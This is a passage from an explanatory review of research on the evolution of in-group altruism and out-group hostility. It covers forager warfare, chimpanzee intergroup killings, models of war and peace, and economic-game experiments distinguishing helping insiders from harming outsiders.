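Researchers who argue that war began early also question whether recent foragers are a fair sample. Many lived under colonial governments or beside more powerful farmers, and either could have suppressed fighting between bands. *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* (Wrangham and Glowacki, 2012) therefore concentrates on foragers whose neighbours were also foragers. But there are few such cases, and most records of them date from after contact with Europeans.

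*Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes prehistoric mass graves as a challenge to the older view that our ancestors were relatively peaceful. *Inter-group violence among early Holocene hunter-gatherers of West Turkana, Kenya* (Mirazón Lahr and colleagues, 2016) reports the remains of at least 27 people who died about 10,000 years ago at Nataruk in Kenya. Ten of the 12 most complete skeletons showed signs of a violent death. The site shows that foragers sometimes massacred each other, but not how often. It also dates from late in human evolution, and earlier skeletons are too scarce to show whether massacres were common or rare before then.

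Even a reliable death rate wouldn't settle whether the models are right. In the Choi and Bowles simulation, altruism spreads because groups with more fighters take land from groups with fewer. A long feud that killed equal numbers on both sides and moved no boundaries would only reduce the number of fighters. Bones and arrowheads seldom show what researchers would need to know to test the models: who won early conflicts, whether the winners took the losers' land, and whether the winning groups had been more cooperative beforehand.

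### What chimpanzees can show

Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, and researchers can watch them fight. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) combines records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades. It reports 152 killings, of which researchers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. About two-thirds were attacks on members of other communities. The attackers typically outnumbered their victims eight to one.

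*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) describes how these conflicts arise. Chimpanzees usually spend the day in small, changing parties, but they bunch together and travel silently when they patrol the borders of their territory. Most victims of killings between groups are adult males and infants. Neighbouring groups are hostile to each other at nearly all well-studied sites. The exceptions are Bossou in Guinea, where human settlements surround the chimpanzees, and Fongoli in Senegal, where the chimpanzees live at low density over a very large range. Researchers have seen no killings between groups at either site.

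Experiments and mathematical models together suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to one. In one set of experiments, researchers played the recorded call of an unfamiliar male to wild chimpanzees. Parties approached only if they included at least three adult males.

This caution lets chimpanzees cooperate to kill outsiders without much altruism, so they are a poor example of parochial altruism. Lemoine and colleagues use the term "parochial cooperation" instead, because they know of no evidence that non-human animals sacrifice themselves in such conflicts. A male who joins seven others in attacking a lone stranger takes far less risk than the warriors in Choi and Bowles's simulations, and he may gain from a larger territory.

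Wrangham and Glowacki propose that humans evolved to be equally cautious. They argue that people who sacrifice themselves in war do so because of rewards, punishment and coercion in their own societies, not because they inherited a taste for risk. If so, natural selection might explain low-risk attacks such as ambushes, but we would need culture to explain why a soldier charges a machine gun.

It is also hard to infer what our common ancestor was like. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, but Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in the four bonobo communities they examined. Lemoine and colleagues think the prerequisites of human parochial altruism were probably present in the common ancestor. Chimpanzees and humans might also have developed lethal raids separately, or bonobos might have lost them.

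### Cooperation without war

Another problem for theories based on war is that chimpanzee groups also fight violently, yet chimpanzees cooperate on a far smaller scale than humans do. So conflict between groups can't be enough by itself to explain human cooperation. Two rival theories start from ways early humans may have needed each other more than chimpanzees do.

One theory traces human cooperation to shared child care. Human children depend on adults for many years, and a mother can raise more of them if fathers, grandmothers and others help. Selection could then favour people who share food, notice what children need and tolerate each other around them. Chimpanzees do not share child care in this way.

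In the other route, people must work together to hunt large animals or gather enough food, so each has a stake in keeping capable partners alive. People can also avoid partners who take more than their share, which gives everyone a reason to be fair. Chimpanzees sometimes hunt in groups, but they probably don't need to in order to survive.

Lemoine and colleagues see the absence of these two pressures as an advantage because it lets them study the effect of conflict between groups on its own. They find that chimpanzees cooperate more closely when outsiders threaten them. But the same comparison suggests that something besides war made humans unusual.

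Neither rival theory requires an enemy group. Both could explain why people favour their own group, since people would care most about those they depend on and may also favour insiders because they expect help in return. But neither explains why someone would accept a personal loss to hurt a stranger.

The theories can also be combined with one about conflict. Tomasello and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, suggest that people first became cooperative because they had to forage together, and that population growth and competition between groups later led them to extend this cooperation to the whole group.

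### What peace is worth

A group that attacks its neighbours gives up whatever it would have gained from them in peace. Suppose a herding group has an even chance of seizing pasture that would support 20 extra cattle. The raid would bring in 10 cattle on average, and the group expects casualties and other losses equivalent to 6. If the groups have no other dealings, the raiders gain 4 cattle on average. If the raid would also end trade worth 5 cattle, they lose 1, so even a group that is indifferent to its neighbours' welfare will leave them alone.

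A hostile group might attack anyway. With an outsider weight of minus 0.5, it would count its neighbours' expected loss of 10 cattle as a gain of 5. The raid would then seem worth 4 cattle, despite the lost trade. Trade can therefore keep a group peaceful, but it has to be worth more if the group is hostile than if it is indifferent.

Ross and Pisor cite historical evidence that trade can have this effect. Between 1850 and 1950, South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims than other places, although their populations were more mixed. In the explanation they cite, both communities had profited from trade and built lasting institutions to protect it. Marriages between European royal families also seem to have made wars less frequent, by giving rulers relatives on the other side. The towns and families weren't chosen at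 random, so other differences may have contributed, but both cases are hard to explain if people are always hostile to outsiders.

Powerful groups may also keep the peace by making concessions. Foraging theorists have long argued that an animal should let others take its food when defending it would harm the animal more than losing the food. Ross and Pisor apply the same reasoning to groups, and their argument matches the tolerated theft in Rusch's simulation.

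So far, we have treated each group as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose war may not be the ones who fight it. Lehmann and Feldman assumed that fathers control whether their sons are brave. They note that selection for bravery could be half as strong if sons decided for themselves, because a son's death is a smaller genetic loss to his father than to the son himself. In *Leaders of war*, Sankey, Hunt and colleagues modelled groups in which a leader can start a conflict and keep much of the benefit while the followers suffer the losses. The leader can then gain from starting a war even if the group as a whole would have been better off at peace.

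*Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) examines the same conflict of interest between soldiers and their commanders. In its model, soldiers on opposite sides of a front line can settle into a stable pattern of sparing each other, but if commanders enforce fighting strongly enough, full conflict becomes the only stable outcome. Peace therefore depends partly on reducing what those who order war gain from it.

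Competition between groups can favour altruism and hostility together, as Choi and Bowles proposed. How much hostility it favours depends on what the people who start a fight could gain from it and what they would have gained from peace.

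## Experiments that separate helping insiders from harming outsiders

A soldier helps his own side by hurting the other, so his behaviour doesn't show whether he wants to help or to hurt. In a laboratory, experimenters decide what each choice costs and who gains or loses from it. They can offer people a way to help their group without hurting anyone and see how many take it.

### One choice with two effects

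The standard laboratory model of group conflict is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Two groups of three people play it, and each player has tokens to keep or contribute. In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel, 2015), a kept token is worth 2 to its owner. A contributed token pays 1 to each member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 1 from each member of the other group.

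A contributor therefore gives up 1, gives teammates 2 between them, and takes 3 from outsiders. Each player earns 2 per token if all six keep their tokens, but nothing if all six contribute, because the gains and losses cancel out.

With weights α for insiders and γ for outsiders, as before, a player contributes when

2α − 3γ > 1

Very different people can meet this condition, and very different people can fail it.

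| Player | α | γ | 2α − 3γ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted to teammates, slightly kind to outsiders | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | contributes |
| Cares nothing for teammates, hostile to outsiders | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | contributes |
| Devoted to teammates, kinder to outsiders | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | keeps |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | keeps |

An experimenter can't tell from the choices alone whether a player who contributes wants to help their own group or harm the other, or whether a player who doesn't contribute is selfish or trying to spare the other group.

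Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) compared this game with one that had the same payoffs inside the group but no effect on a rival group. Players contributed roughly twice as much when there was a rival to harm, according to Weisel and Zultan's *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*. This is odd if players care about everyone's earnings, because contributing raises total earnings in the game without a rival and lowers them in the game with one. Having a rival might have made players more loyal to their own group, or they might have enjoyed beating the other group.

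The doubling may also be fragile. Weisel and Zultan repeated the comparison with 444 participants in Germany and varied only how they explained the payoffs. Some participants saw a table based on the difference between the two groups' contributions, as in the original study. Of these, 38% contributed without a rival group and 42% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Others read how each contribution would affect each person, and 42% of them contributed without a rival group but only 22% with one.

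The same payoffs can produce slightly more giving in a conflict or about half as much, depending on whether people think about groups or individuals. Weisel and Zultan suggest that their participants may have been less public-spirited than the Israelis in the 1994 study, since the more generous of their German participants tended to give more when there was a rival.

### A way to help without harming

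Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) solved the problem of mixed motives by adding a second pool. Their game, which they introduced in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, has the long name "intergroup prisoner's dilemma-maximizing difference", or IPD-MD. With the same payoffs as before, each token has these effects:

| Use of one token | Player | Each of two teammates | Each of three outsiders |
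|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Between-group pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Both pools cost the contributor the same and help teammates equally, so the choice between them depends only on what the player wants for outsiders. Players prefer the within-group pool if their outsider weight is positive and the between-group pool if it is negative. Keeping tokens is also easier to interpret now, because a player who wants to spare outsiders can still contribute to the within-group pool.

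Indifference is harder to identify in this game. A player with an outsider weight of exactly zero has no reason to prefer either pool and might choose one at random, in which case a group of indifferent contributors should divide their tokens about evenly. Contributing to the between-group pool also costs the player no more than helping teammates harmlessly, so it doesn't show that the player would pay extra to hurt outsiders.

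*"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) compares two versions of the dilemma. In the ordinary version, players contributed about 30% of what they had, even though this harmed the other group. When they could also contribute to a pool that didn't harm the other group, only about 6% went to the harmful pool, and total contributions rose. This contradicts a prediction of social identity theory, which holds that people want their group to do better than others. People with that motive should have used the harmful pool, since it leaves the other group further behind at no extra cost.

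These results are consistent with people placing a small positive weight on outsiders' welfare. Many people will hurt outsiders if that is the only way to help their own group, but few will do it when a harmless way costs the same.

In a later experiment, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein had groups play repeatedly. Some groups could use only the harmful pool for a number of rounds before the harmless one became available. Even after this history of conflict, they put very little into the harmful pool once they had a choice.

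There are two reasons for caution. First, studies of this game have always explained the payoffs person by person, and Weisel and Zultan point out that their own participants gave less when there was a rival if the payoffs were explained this way. Showing participants a table that compares the groups' payoffs might lead them to do more harm. Second, adding a pool may increase contributions simply because it gives people another option. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* cites evidence that people at first give much more to a public good when it is listed as two identical options.

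### What discussion does

Halevy and colleagues let some groups talk among themselves before playing. Discussion increased contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. When there is no harmless pool, discussion affects the other group very differently.

Mäs and Dijkstra (2014), in *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?*, tested for hostility by reversing the effect on outsiders. Each player could keep 10 units of money or contribute some to a fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared among the player's group of three. Each unit contributed also took 1.5 units from the other group in the "conflict" version and gave that group 1.5 units in the "harmony" version. Players with a negative outsider weight should have contributed more in the conflict version, but on average players did not. Because the method compares averages, it could miss a hostile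 minority. The formal argument for it also assumes that players respond only to what their own teammates do.

When teammates could send each other short messages, they contributed 89% of their money to the conflict. Players ended up with about 5.6 units on average, compared with the 10 they would have kept by doing nothing. Mäs and Dijkstra found no sign that players gave more because they felt guilty about breaking promises. Their exploratory analysis suggests that players responded to encouragement and thanks from teammates.

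In both experiments, discussion made people more willing to give to their group. This greatly harmed outsiders when every contribution hurt them, but did them no harm when people could give to a harmless pool instead. Friendly messages between teammates can therefore make a conflict worse even if nobody wants to hurt the other side.

### Football fans and party supporters

Groups formed in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, most of whom went to at least some of their club's home games. The clubs were two pairs of old rivals, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, and Köln and Leverkusen. Each fan joined two others from the same club and faced three fans of a bitter rival, three fans of a club with no special rivalry, or three more fans of their own club.

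Fans could keep €40 or contribute it to give €20 to each member of their group. In the ordinary dilemma, contributing also took €20 from each outsider, and 58% of fans contributed. When they could also choose a pool that helped their group without harming outsiders, 79% contributed, with 56% using the harmless pool and 23% the harmful one. The 23% harm rate was much higher than in the earlier experiments.

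But the fans who caused harm may not have been acting on the rivalry. Weisel and Böhm found no sign that fans were more likely to harm bitter rivals than to harm fellow supporters of their own club. If rivalry explained the harm, fellow supporters should have harmed each other less. Some fans may have seen the game itself as a contest, and others may have been indifferent and picked the harmful pool by chance. The comparison had only about 44 fans per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

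The stakes were also lower than they look. Weisel and Böhm paid only six randomly chosen fans, so a decision about €40 was worth about 60 cents on average. This may help explain why so many fans were generous, and may also have made harm seem less serious.

A second study used 1,550 students who each supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties. Except when the outsiders supported one far-right party, the students harmed outsiders less often than the football fans did. As with the fans, stronger rivalry between mainstream parties made no clear difference to how often the students used the harmful pool.

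The exception was the National Democratic Party, which supporters of all four mainstream parties saw as morally opposed to them. About half of the students who contributed chose the harmful pool when they faced its supporters, far more than in other pairings, but the rest still avoided harming people whose politics they found immoral. Only 14 of the students who responded to the invitation supported the National Democrats, and Weisel and Böhm excluded them, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated supporters of the mainstream parties.

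### Refusing to help

Weisel and Böhm also devised a version in which nobody could harm anyone. A contribution to the between-group pool gives €20 to each outsider as well as to each insider, while the within-group pool still helps only insiders. A fan who chooses the within-group pool saves no money by excluding the outsiders.

People treated outsiders differently in the two versions. Among football fans, 23% harmed outsiders in the harmful version, and 35% refused them free help in the helpful one. The difference was only marginally significant among the fans but clear among the students. A player's outsider weight should instead lead to the same decision in both versions. Someone with a positive weight should spare outsiders in the harmful version and help them in the helpful one, and someone with a negative weight should do the opposite.

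Rivalry now mattered too, with 60% of fans choosing to help only their own group when they faced a bitter rival. Among students who contributed when facing the National Democrats' supporters, 85% made the same choice. If these students had been indifferent, roughly half would have helped the outsiders as well, so many of them must have preferred that the outsiders get nothing.

People may find it easier to act on such a preference by withholding help because they judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. A fan who doesn't give a rival €20 can think of himself as having done nothing to him, which he can't do if he takes €20 from him. Weisel and Böhm also suggest that reputation plays a part. Harming another group makes a person look less admirable but more dominant, whereas helping a rival group can make them look both less admirable and weaker. They also raise the possibility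 that people in Western societies think more about gaining good things than about avoiding bad ones, and so discriminate mainly when they hand out benefits.

The outsider weight therefore only approximates how people behave. A person may refuse both to give a rival €20 and to take €20 from him, as if a separate rule against causing harm applied in addition to any dislike. Someone who had seen only the refusal to give would predict too much aggression.

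Weisel had the same 144 Israeli students play both versions, with ten tokens in each. Students who put more tokens into harming outsiders also tended to put more into the option that withheld help. The correlation was 0.48 when they played the harmful version first and 0.72 when they played the helpful version first. Withholding free help therefore seems to reflect some of the same motive as causing harm, even though more people are willing to withhold help than to cause harm.

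The order of the games also mattered. Students who could help outsiders in the first game did much less harm in the second, but being able to harm outsiders first made no difference to how much students helped later. Weisel's explanation is that students who wanted to favour their own group learned in the helpful version to choose the within-group pool, and choosing it again in the harmful version did outsiders no harm.

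### Victims who can't hit back

In the IPD-MD game, each group can harm the other. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* proposes that people behave peacefully in this game because they expect retaliation. It reports an experiment in which 48 participants, in groups of three, could harm other groups that could not retaliate.

In each of six rounds, these participants had 30 units of money to keep or divide among three projects. Each unit they put into project A became two units for their own group, and the experimenters supplied the extra one. Project B paid the group the same, but the extra unit came from the victims. Each unit they put into project C benefited nobody and took one unit from the victims.

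On average, participants put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Between 30 and 40% of what they contributed went to projects that harmed the victims, although project A would have helped their own group just as much.

Participants then explained their choices in their own words. Of the 33 who had used project B, 12 wrote that they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, and another five wrote that they wanted to harm it. Only three said they were indifferent between A and B, and six thought B was the safest or most profitable project. People can misreport their own motives, but few have a reason to pretend to be spiteful. These answers are the best evidence among these experiments that some people want outsiders to lose.

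Project C benefits no one, so using it seems a purer sign of hostility, and 18 of the 48 used it at least once. The small sums spent on C don't show that hostility was rare, because even a hateful participant has little reason to use it. Project B inflicts the same loss on the victims for a third of the cost, and it also helps teammates.

It isn't clear that fear of retaliation explains the difference from earlier studies. Weisel and Böhm's football fans made a single choice without seeing what the others did, so nobody could retaliate against them either. The menu may have mattered more, because two of its three projects harmed the victims and participants might have assumed they were supposed to try those projects.

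### Punishing outsiders in Papua New Guinea

The economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr studied punishment, a kind of harm that people often regard as justified, in two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other. *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes their three-player game. A giver receives 10 kina, about a good day's wages, and decides how much to pass to a receiver. A punisher receives 5 kina and can spend up to 2 of them to fine the giver, who loses 3 kina for each one spent.

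Each punisher decided in advance what to do about every amount the giver might pass on, from 0 to 10 kina. All players knew which group the other two belonged to, but not who they were. The experimenters compared four combinations:

| Who belongs to the same group | Punishment for unfair giving |
|---|---|
| Receiver and punisher | highest |
| All three | high |
| Giver and punisher | much lower |
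| Giver and receiver | much lower |

Punishers mainly cared about whether the victim belonged to their own group, and they defended that victim against insiders as well as outsiders. They fined outsiders much less for being mean to other outsiders. A punisher who paid to fine outsiders simply out of dislike would have done so whichever group the victim belonged to, because the price and the damage were the same.

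When the victim was an insider, punishers were also harder on an offending giver from the other group than on one from their own. The experimenters suggest that a reputation for striking back at outsiders may protect everyone in the group.

Givers anticipated this, giving more to members of their own group and being less likely to share equally when the punisher was one of their own. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that if people had expected no punishment, they would have given 57% of the average gift when giver and receiver shared a group, but only 20% when they didn't.

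In all four combinations, punishment rose as gifts became less fair, so people applied the rule about sharing to outsiders too, though less strictly. The experimenters saw this as a problem for theories in which altruism spreads because cooperative groups wipe out others. If outsiders were only competitors, people would have no reason to spend money defending them. The experiment fits Choi and Bowles's model only partly, because participants paid to protect their own people but harmed outsiders mainly when those outsiders had treated an insider badly.

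### Are generous people more hostile?

None of this tests whether the people who help their own group most are also the most willing to hurt outsiders. The largest study on this question is Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*. It randomly assigned 4,846 online workers, most of them American, to a yellow or a purple team. Participants showed how close they felt to each team by moving a circle representing themselves towards or away from one representing the team.

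They then voted on a winning colour. If at least 60 or 70% of them, depending on the session, chose the same colour, that team's members received $2 each and the other team's between $0.50 and $1. If neither colour had enough votes, nobody received anything. A person who kept voting for a losing team therefore risked their own payment and might deprive the other team of a larger one. Finally, each participant could share 40 cents with a stranger who had not played.

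People who gave the stranger more showed less preference for their own team and were more willing to vote for the other colour when it was ahead. They felt closer to both teams, but especially to the other one. The effects were tiny. Generosity accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in team preference, so it would be almost useless for predicting how any one person treats outsiders. But if generous people tended to be more hostile to outsiders, they should have shown a stronger preference for their own team.

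One weakness of this test is that the stranger was also an outsider. People who are kind to one outsider may well be kind to others, whereas a parochial altruist would be generous only to teammates, and Mosleh and colleagues did not measure generosity to teammates. They also cite six earlier studies, of which two found that more generous people were more parochial, one found no relationship and three found the opposite.

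Some results do link loyalty and harm. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, groups that could harm others gave up 21% more of their money in total than groups that could only help themselves. The gap was clearest in the last three rounds, when cooperation usually declines. We would expect this if hostility helps hold groups together, although roughly a third of the extra money went to the project that helped nobody.

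Weisel's students provide the most direct test, because he asked them how much they cared about their own group. Those who cared more always gave more to it. When they played the harmful version first, they also put more into harming the other group. When they played the helpful version first, caring about the group had no detectable connection with hostility in either game. This suggests that devotion to one's own group doesn't always bring hostility with it, since changing the order of two short games was enough to separate them.

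## What turns favouritism into hostility

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people who favour their own group might come to harm outsiders, including expectations about who will return a favour, ongoing conflict, hormones, inequality and weak institutions. Many of their studies give participants no way to harm anyone, so a finding that something makes people more parochial often means only that they gave outsiders less.

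### Expecting something in return

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people favour insiders because they expect other insiders to treat them well. In his account, people think of a group as a system of exchange. Someone who helps a fellow member earns a good reputation, and other members may later help them in return. Someone who refuses risks losing that help, or even their place in the group. Outsiders don't belong to the system, so helping them earns nothing. He called this bounded generalised reciprocity.

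Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, contrast Yamagishi's theory with those in which people care more about insiders' welfare. If Yamagishi is right, someone could care equally about insiders and outsiders and still favour insiders, because helping them brings more in return.

People also favour insiders in anonymous one-off games, where doing so can't benefit them later. Yamagishi argues that living in groups has made cooperating with insiders a habit, which people follow even when it brings no return. But the habit should depend on the other person knowing that you belong to the same group. Otherwise, you have no reputation to protect and no special reason to expect cooperation.

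Yamagishi and colleagues first tested this with Tajfel's minimal groups. In the original experiments, participants divided points among other people, who were also dividing points among them. As Everett and colleagues describe, Yamagishi's team instead paid some participants a fixed sum, so nobody else's decisions could affect what they earned. Those participants did not favour their own group.

In 1997 Jin and Yamagishi tested whether cooperation within a group depends on members recognising each other. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Some participants knew that they and their partner shared a group and that the partner knew it too. Others knew they shared a group but were told that the partner didn't know. Participants cooperated more with insiders only when the knowledge was mutual. If they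 simply cared more about insiders, they should have cooperated more in both cases.

Later results are less clear-cut. Kajiwara and colleagues (2022) asked 176 students in Kyoto to imagine a similar game, in which they could give a partner up to 300 yen and the partner would receive double. When student and partner knew each other's group, the students favoured insiders by 0.67 standard deviations. When the partner didn't know the student's group, they still favoured insiders by 0.41. Students who worried more about what others thought of them showed slightly more favouritism, with a correlation of about 0.15, but it was almost as high when the partner didn't know their group. No real money was at stake, so the students may have been describing how they thought they ought to behave.

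The best summary of the earlier evidence is *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies. It found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person playing with an insider will be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person playing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

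The effect size for favouritism was 0.42 in games where each player's result depends on what the other does, but only 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other has no say. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew each other's group, and when they moved at the same time and so had to guess what the other would do. These results fit Yamagishi's account, although the 0.19 effect in games like the dictator game suggests that expected return isn't the whole explanation.

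Balliet and colleagues also concluded that people discriminate because they favour insiders, not because they want to treat outsiders badly. Yamagishi's theory implies the same. Under this theory, people would treat outsiders and complete strangers alike, because both fall outside the system of exchange.

### When outsiders do worse than strangers

Two recent studies found that people treated outsiders worse than strangers whose group they didn't know. Imagawa and colleagues (2026) had 287 people in Japan play a stag hunt, in which each player could either take a guaranteed 100 yen or cooperate. Cooperating paid 200 yen if the partner also cooperated, and nothing otherwise.

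| Partner | Chose to cooperate | Expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Stranger | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

Even a selfish player should cooperate in this game if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Someone who refuses to cooperate with an outsider may therefore be afraid of ending up with nothing. The results support this reading, because people's choices closely followed their expectations and were not clearly related to how much they valued each partner's earnings. But participants stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices. Imagawa and colleagues had not predicted the difference between outsiders and strangers, and they warn that it might be due to chance.

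Distrust can't explain the results of the other study, because the later participants could do nothing in return. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,393 people only by which of two painters they preferred. Each person chose between 3,600 points and 2,700 points, and taking the larger sum reduced what a later participant could earn by 900 points. The researchers found that 58% of people took the smaller sum when their successor would be from their own group, 49% when it would be a stranger, and 41% when it would be someone from the other group. The paper's second study, in which 1,781 Japanese people imagined successors who were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality, found the same pattern.

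"Derogation" is a strong word for this. Taking the larger sum gives a player 900 more points and leaves the successor with 900 fewer, so only people who value a successor's points at least as much as their own should refuse it. More than two-fifths of participants gave up the larger sum when the successor was an outsider. The rest may have cared about outsiders a good deal, but less than about themselves. The study does show that people favour insiders even when they can expect nothing back, and that an arbitrary label can make people help outsiders less than they help strangers.

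### Holding a whole group responsible

People with no ill will towards another group may develop some after one of its members treats them badly. In *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers*, Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan (2018) tested whether people retaliate against the offender's group-mates.

The experimenters randomly divided 192 participants into teams of four, which solved puzzles together. Each participant then played a trust game with someone from another team. The sender had 150 tokens and could pass any number to the responder. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the responder decided how much to give back. Afterwards, participants divided 70 tokens between two other people and could not keep any themselves.

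Senders gave about 17 tokens more to a responder who had returned everything than to one who had returned nothing. When the recipient was instead one of the responder's teammates, who had taken no part in the exchange, the difference was about 9 tokens. Senders therefore held a responder's teammates about half as responsible as the responder, although the estimate for teammates is imprecise (standard error 4.5). Responders did not blame a stingy sender's teammates. Hugh-Jones and colleagues suggest that keeping money someone has entrusted to you is a more serious offence than not trusting them, and that people hold the whole group responsible only for serious offences.

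Nobody in this experiment could take tokens from others or pay to hurt them, so it shows only that people withdraw goodwill from a whole group. But the same logic could produce real hostility in a feud, where a killer's cousin becomes an acceptable target. It could also keep the peace, because if everyone in a group might suffer for what one member does, they have a reason to restrain him.

### Before, during and after the Belfast riots

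*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (Silva and Mace, 2015) tested whether conflict makes people both more altruistic towards their own side and more parochial, as the cultural reading of Choi and Bowles's model predicts. Silva and Mace had already measured donations in two Belfast neighbourhoods in May 2012. That December, the city council voted to fly the Union flag at City Hall on only 18 days a year, which set off months of rioting between Protestants, Catholics and the police. Silva and Mace returned in January 2013, during the riots, and again in May and June.

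Assistants went door to door with a questionnaire and paid each respondent five £1 coins for completing it. They then held out a collection box for a local Catholic school, a local Protestant school or the charity Save the Children. Respondents didn't know that the donation was part of an experiment.

During the riots, people gave £1.03 less on average than before, and all three kinds of donation fell. Gifts to schools of the respondent's own religion fell most, by £1.23, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. That estimate is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of £2.58 to a small rise. After the riots, gifts to schools of the respondent's own religion rose by £1.04.

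The riots thus seem to have made people less generous in general, without making them more devoted to their own side. But people who felt more threatened by the other community, or had suffered attacks from it, gave about £0.97 less to the other side's schools and no less to their own side or to the charity. A personal sense of threat may therefore reduce generosity only towards the other side, unlike living near a riot. The riots raised this sense of threat only slightly.

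The study is small. Only 49 of its 228 donations came from before the riots, and those were split among three kinds of box. When the assistants kept count of their attempts, only 8% of the doors they knocked on led to a completed questionnaire. The riot survey also took place just after Christmas, when people may have had less to spare. A donation box offers no way to hurt anyone, so the experiment couldn't detect any increase in hostility after the riots.

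Other studies have found more cooperation after violence, but Silva and Mace point out that most of them didn't establish whether the recipients were insiders. One study tested elderly Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war they punished stingy partners and rewarded generous ones more than before, but their own opening offers did not change. All the players were Israelis from the same ethnic group, so the study didn't measure how they would have treated the enemy.

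Ross and Pisor cite a study of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia between 1990 and 1993, mostly attacks by Bosnian Serbs on Muslims. Attacks were more likely where the two populations were similar in size and where the Muslim population was growing faster. This fits the idea that people become violent when they fear losing their dominant position, but armed groups may also have chosen those places for strategic reasons.

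### Oxytocin, stress and testosterone

The best-known biological explanation involves oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in childbirth and in bonding between mothers and infants. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo before they played the IPD-MD game. The men given oxytocin put more into the pool that helped their own group without hurting the other group, but no more into the pool that hurt the other group. In a further experiment, oxytocin made men less willing to cooperate with rivals who could do their group serious damage, which De Dreu and colleagues interpreted as defence.

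These were small experiments, and later work has cast doubt on the wider field. In 2020 a large replication failed to confirm that oxytocin makes people more trusting, the finding that had inspired much of this research. The replication didn't involve rival groups, so it doesn't directly refute the 2010 results. But even if those results are correct, they mostly concern loyalty and self-defence, and give little reason to think that oxytocin makes people want to hurt outsiders.

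Stress may also turn favouritism into hostility, because it can make people either more aggressive or more eager for company. Schweda, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation*, suspected that it does both at once, making people more aggressive towards outsiders and friendlier towards insiders. They put about half of their 202 participants through a standard stress test, then had everyone play the IPD-MD game against people who supposedly held radically opposed political views.

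The test raised participants' heart rates and stress hormones but had no detectable effect on how they played. Whether stressed or not, they put nearly three times as much into the harmless pool as into the harmful one. The data favoured no overall effect by more than eight to one, but a small effect is still possible.

Schweda and colleagues found that people whose heart rates rose more put more into the harmful pool and less into the harmless one. But a second marker of the same bodily response, an enzyme in saliva, showed no such pattern. The stress hormone cortisol was linked to helping insiders only in an exploratory analysis that took testosterone into account. When researchers test this many combinations, they are likely to find a few links by chance.

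*Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* (Diekhof, Wittmer and Reimers, 2014) measured natural testosterone levels in 50 male football fans. The fans then played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide ten points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The participants responded to offers that supposedly came from fans of their own team, a team they felt neutral about, the team they hated most, or an unknown cricket team.

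This game can reveal hostility more clearly than most because anyone who rejects an offer also gives up their own share. Rejecting an even split takes five points from each player. If harming the proposer were the responder's only aim in doing so, his outsider weight would have to be below minus 1. The fans rejected more offers, including fair ones, when the proposer's team was more distant or more disliked.

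The fans then played again in a contest between the groups. They rejected more offers from outsiders than before, and the increase was largest when men with high testosterone received fair offers from fans of the hated team or of cricket. These men were also more generous to fellow fans in a later set of hypothetical offers. This looks like parochial altruism that appears only under competition.

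But the experimenters had told the fans that, in the contest, their team could win extra points by keeping the other groups' rewards low. A man who rejected a rival's fair offer might have been loyal to his team, or keen to win, without wishing the rival any harm. The contest always came second, so practice or boredom might also have affected the results. And since Diekhof and colleagues measured testosterone without changing it, the men with high levels may have differed in other ways that affected how they played.

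### Perceived need in two Colombian communities

Ross and Pisor studied two communities in rural Colombia, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the indigenous Emberá. In both places the Afrocolombian households in the study were on average about 3.7 times as wealthy as the Emberá ones. On the coast everyone agreed that the Emberá were poorer, but inland many Afrocolombians thought the Emberá were well off, apparently because a more prosperous Emberá community lived nearby.

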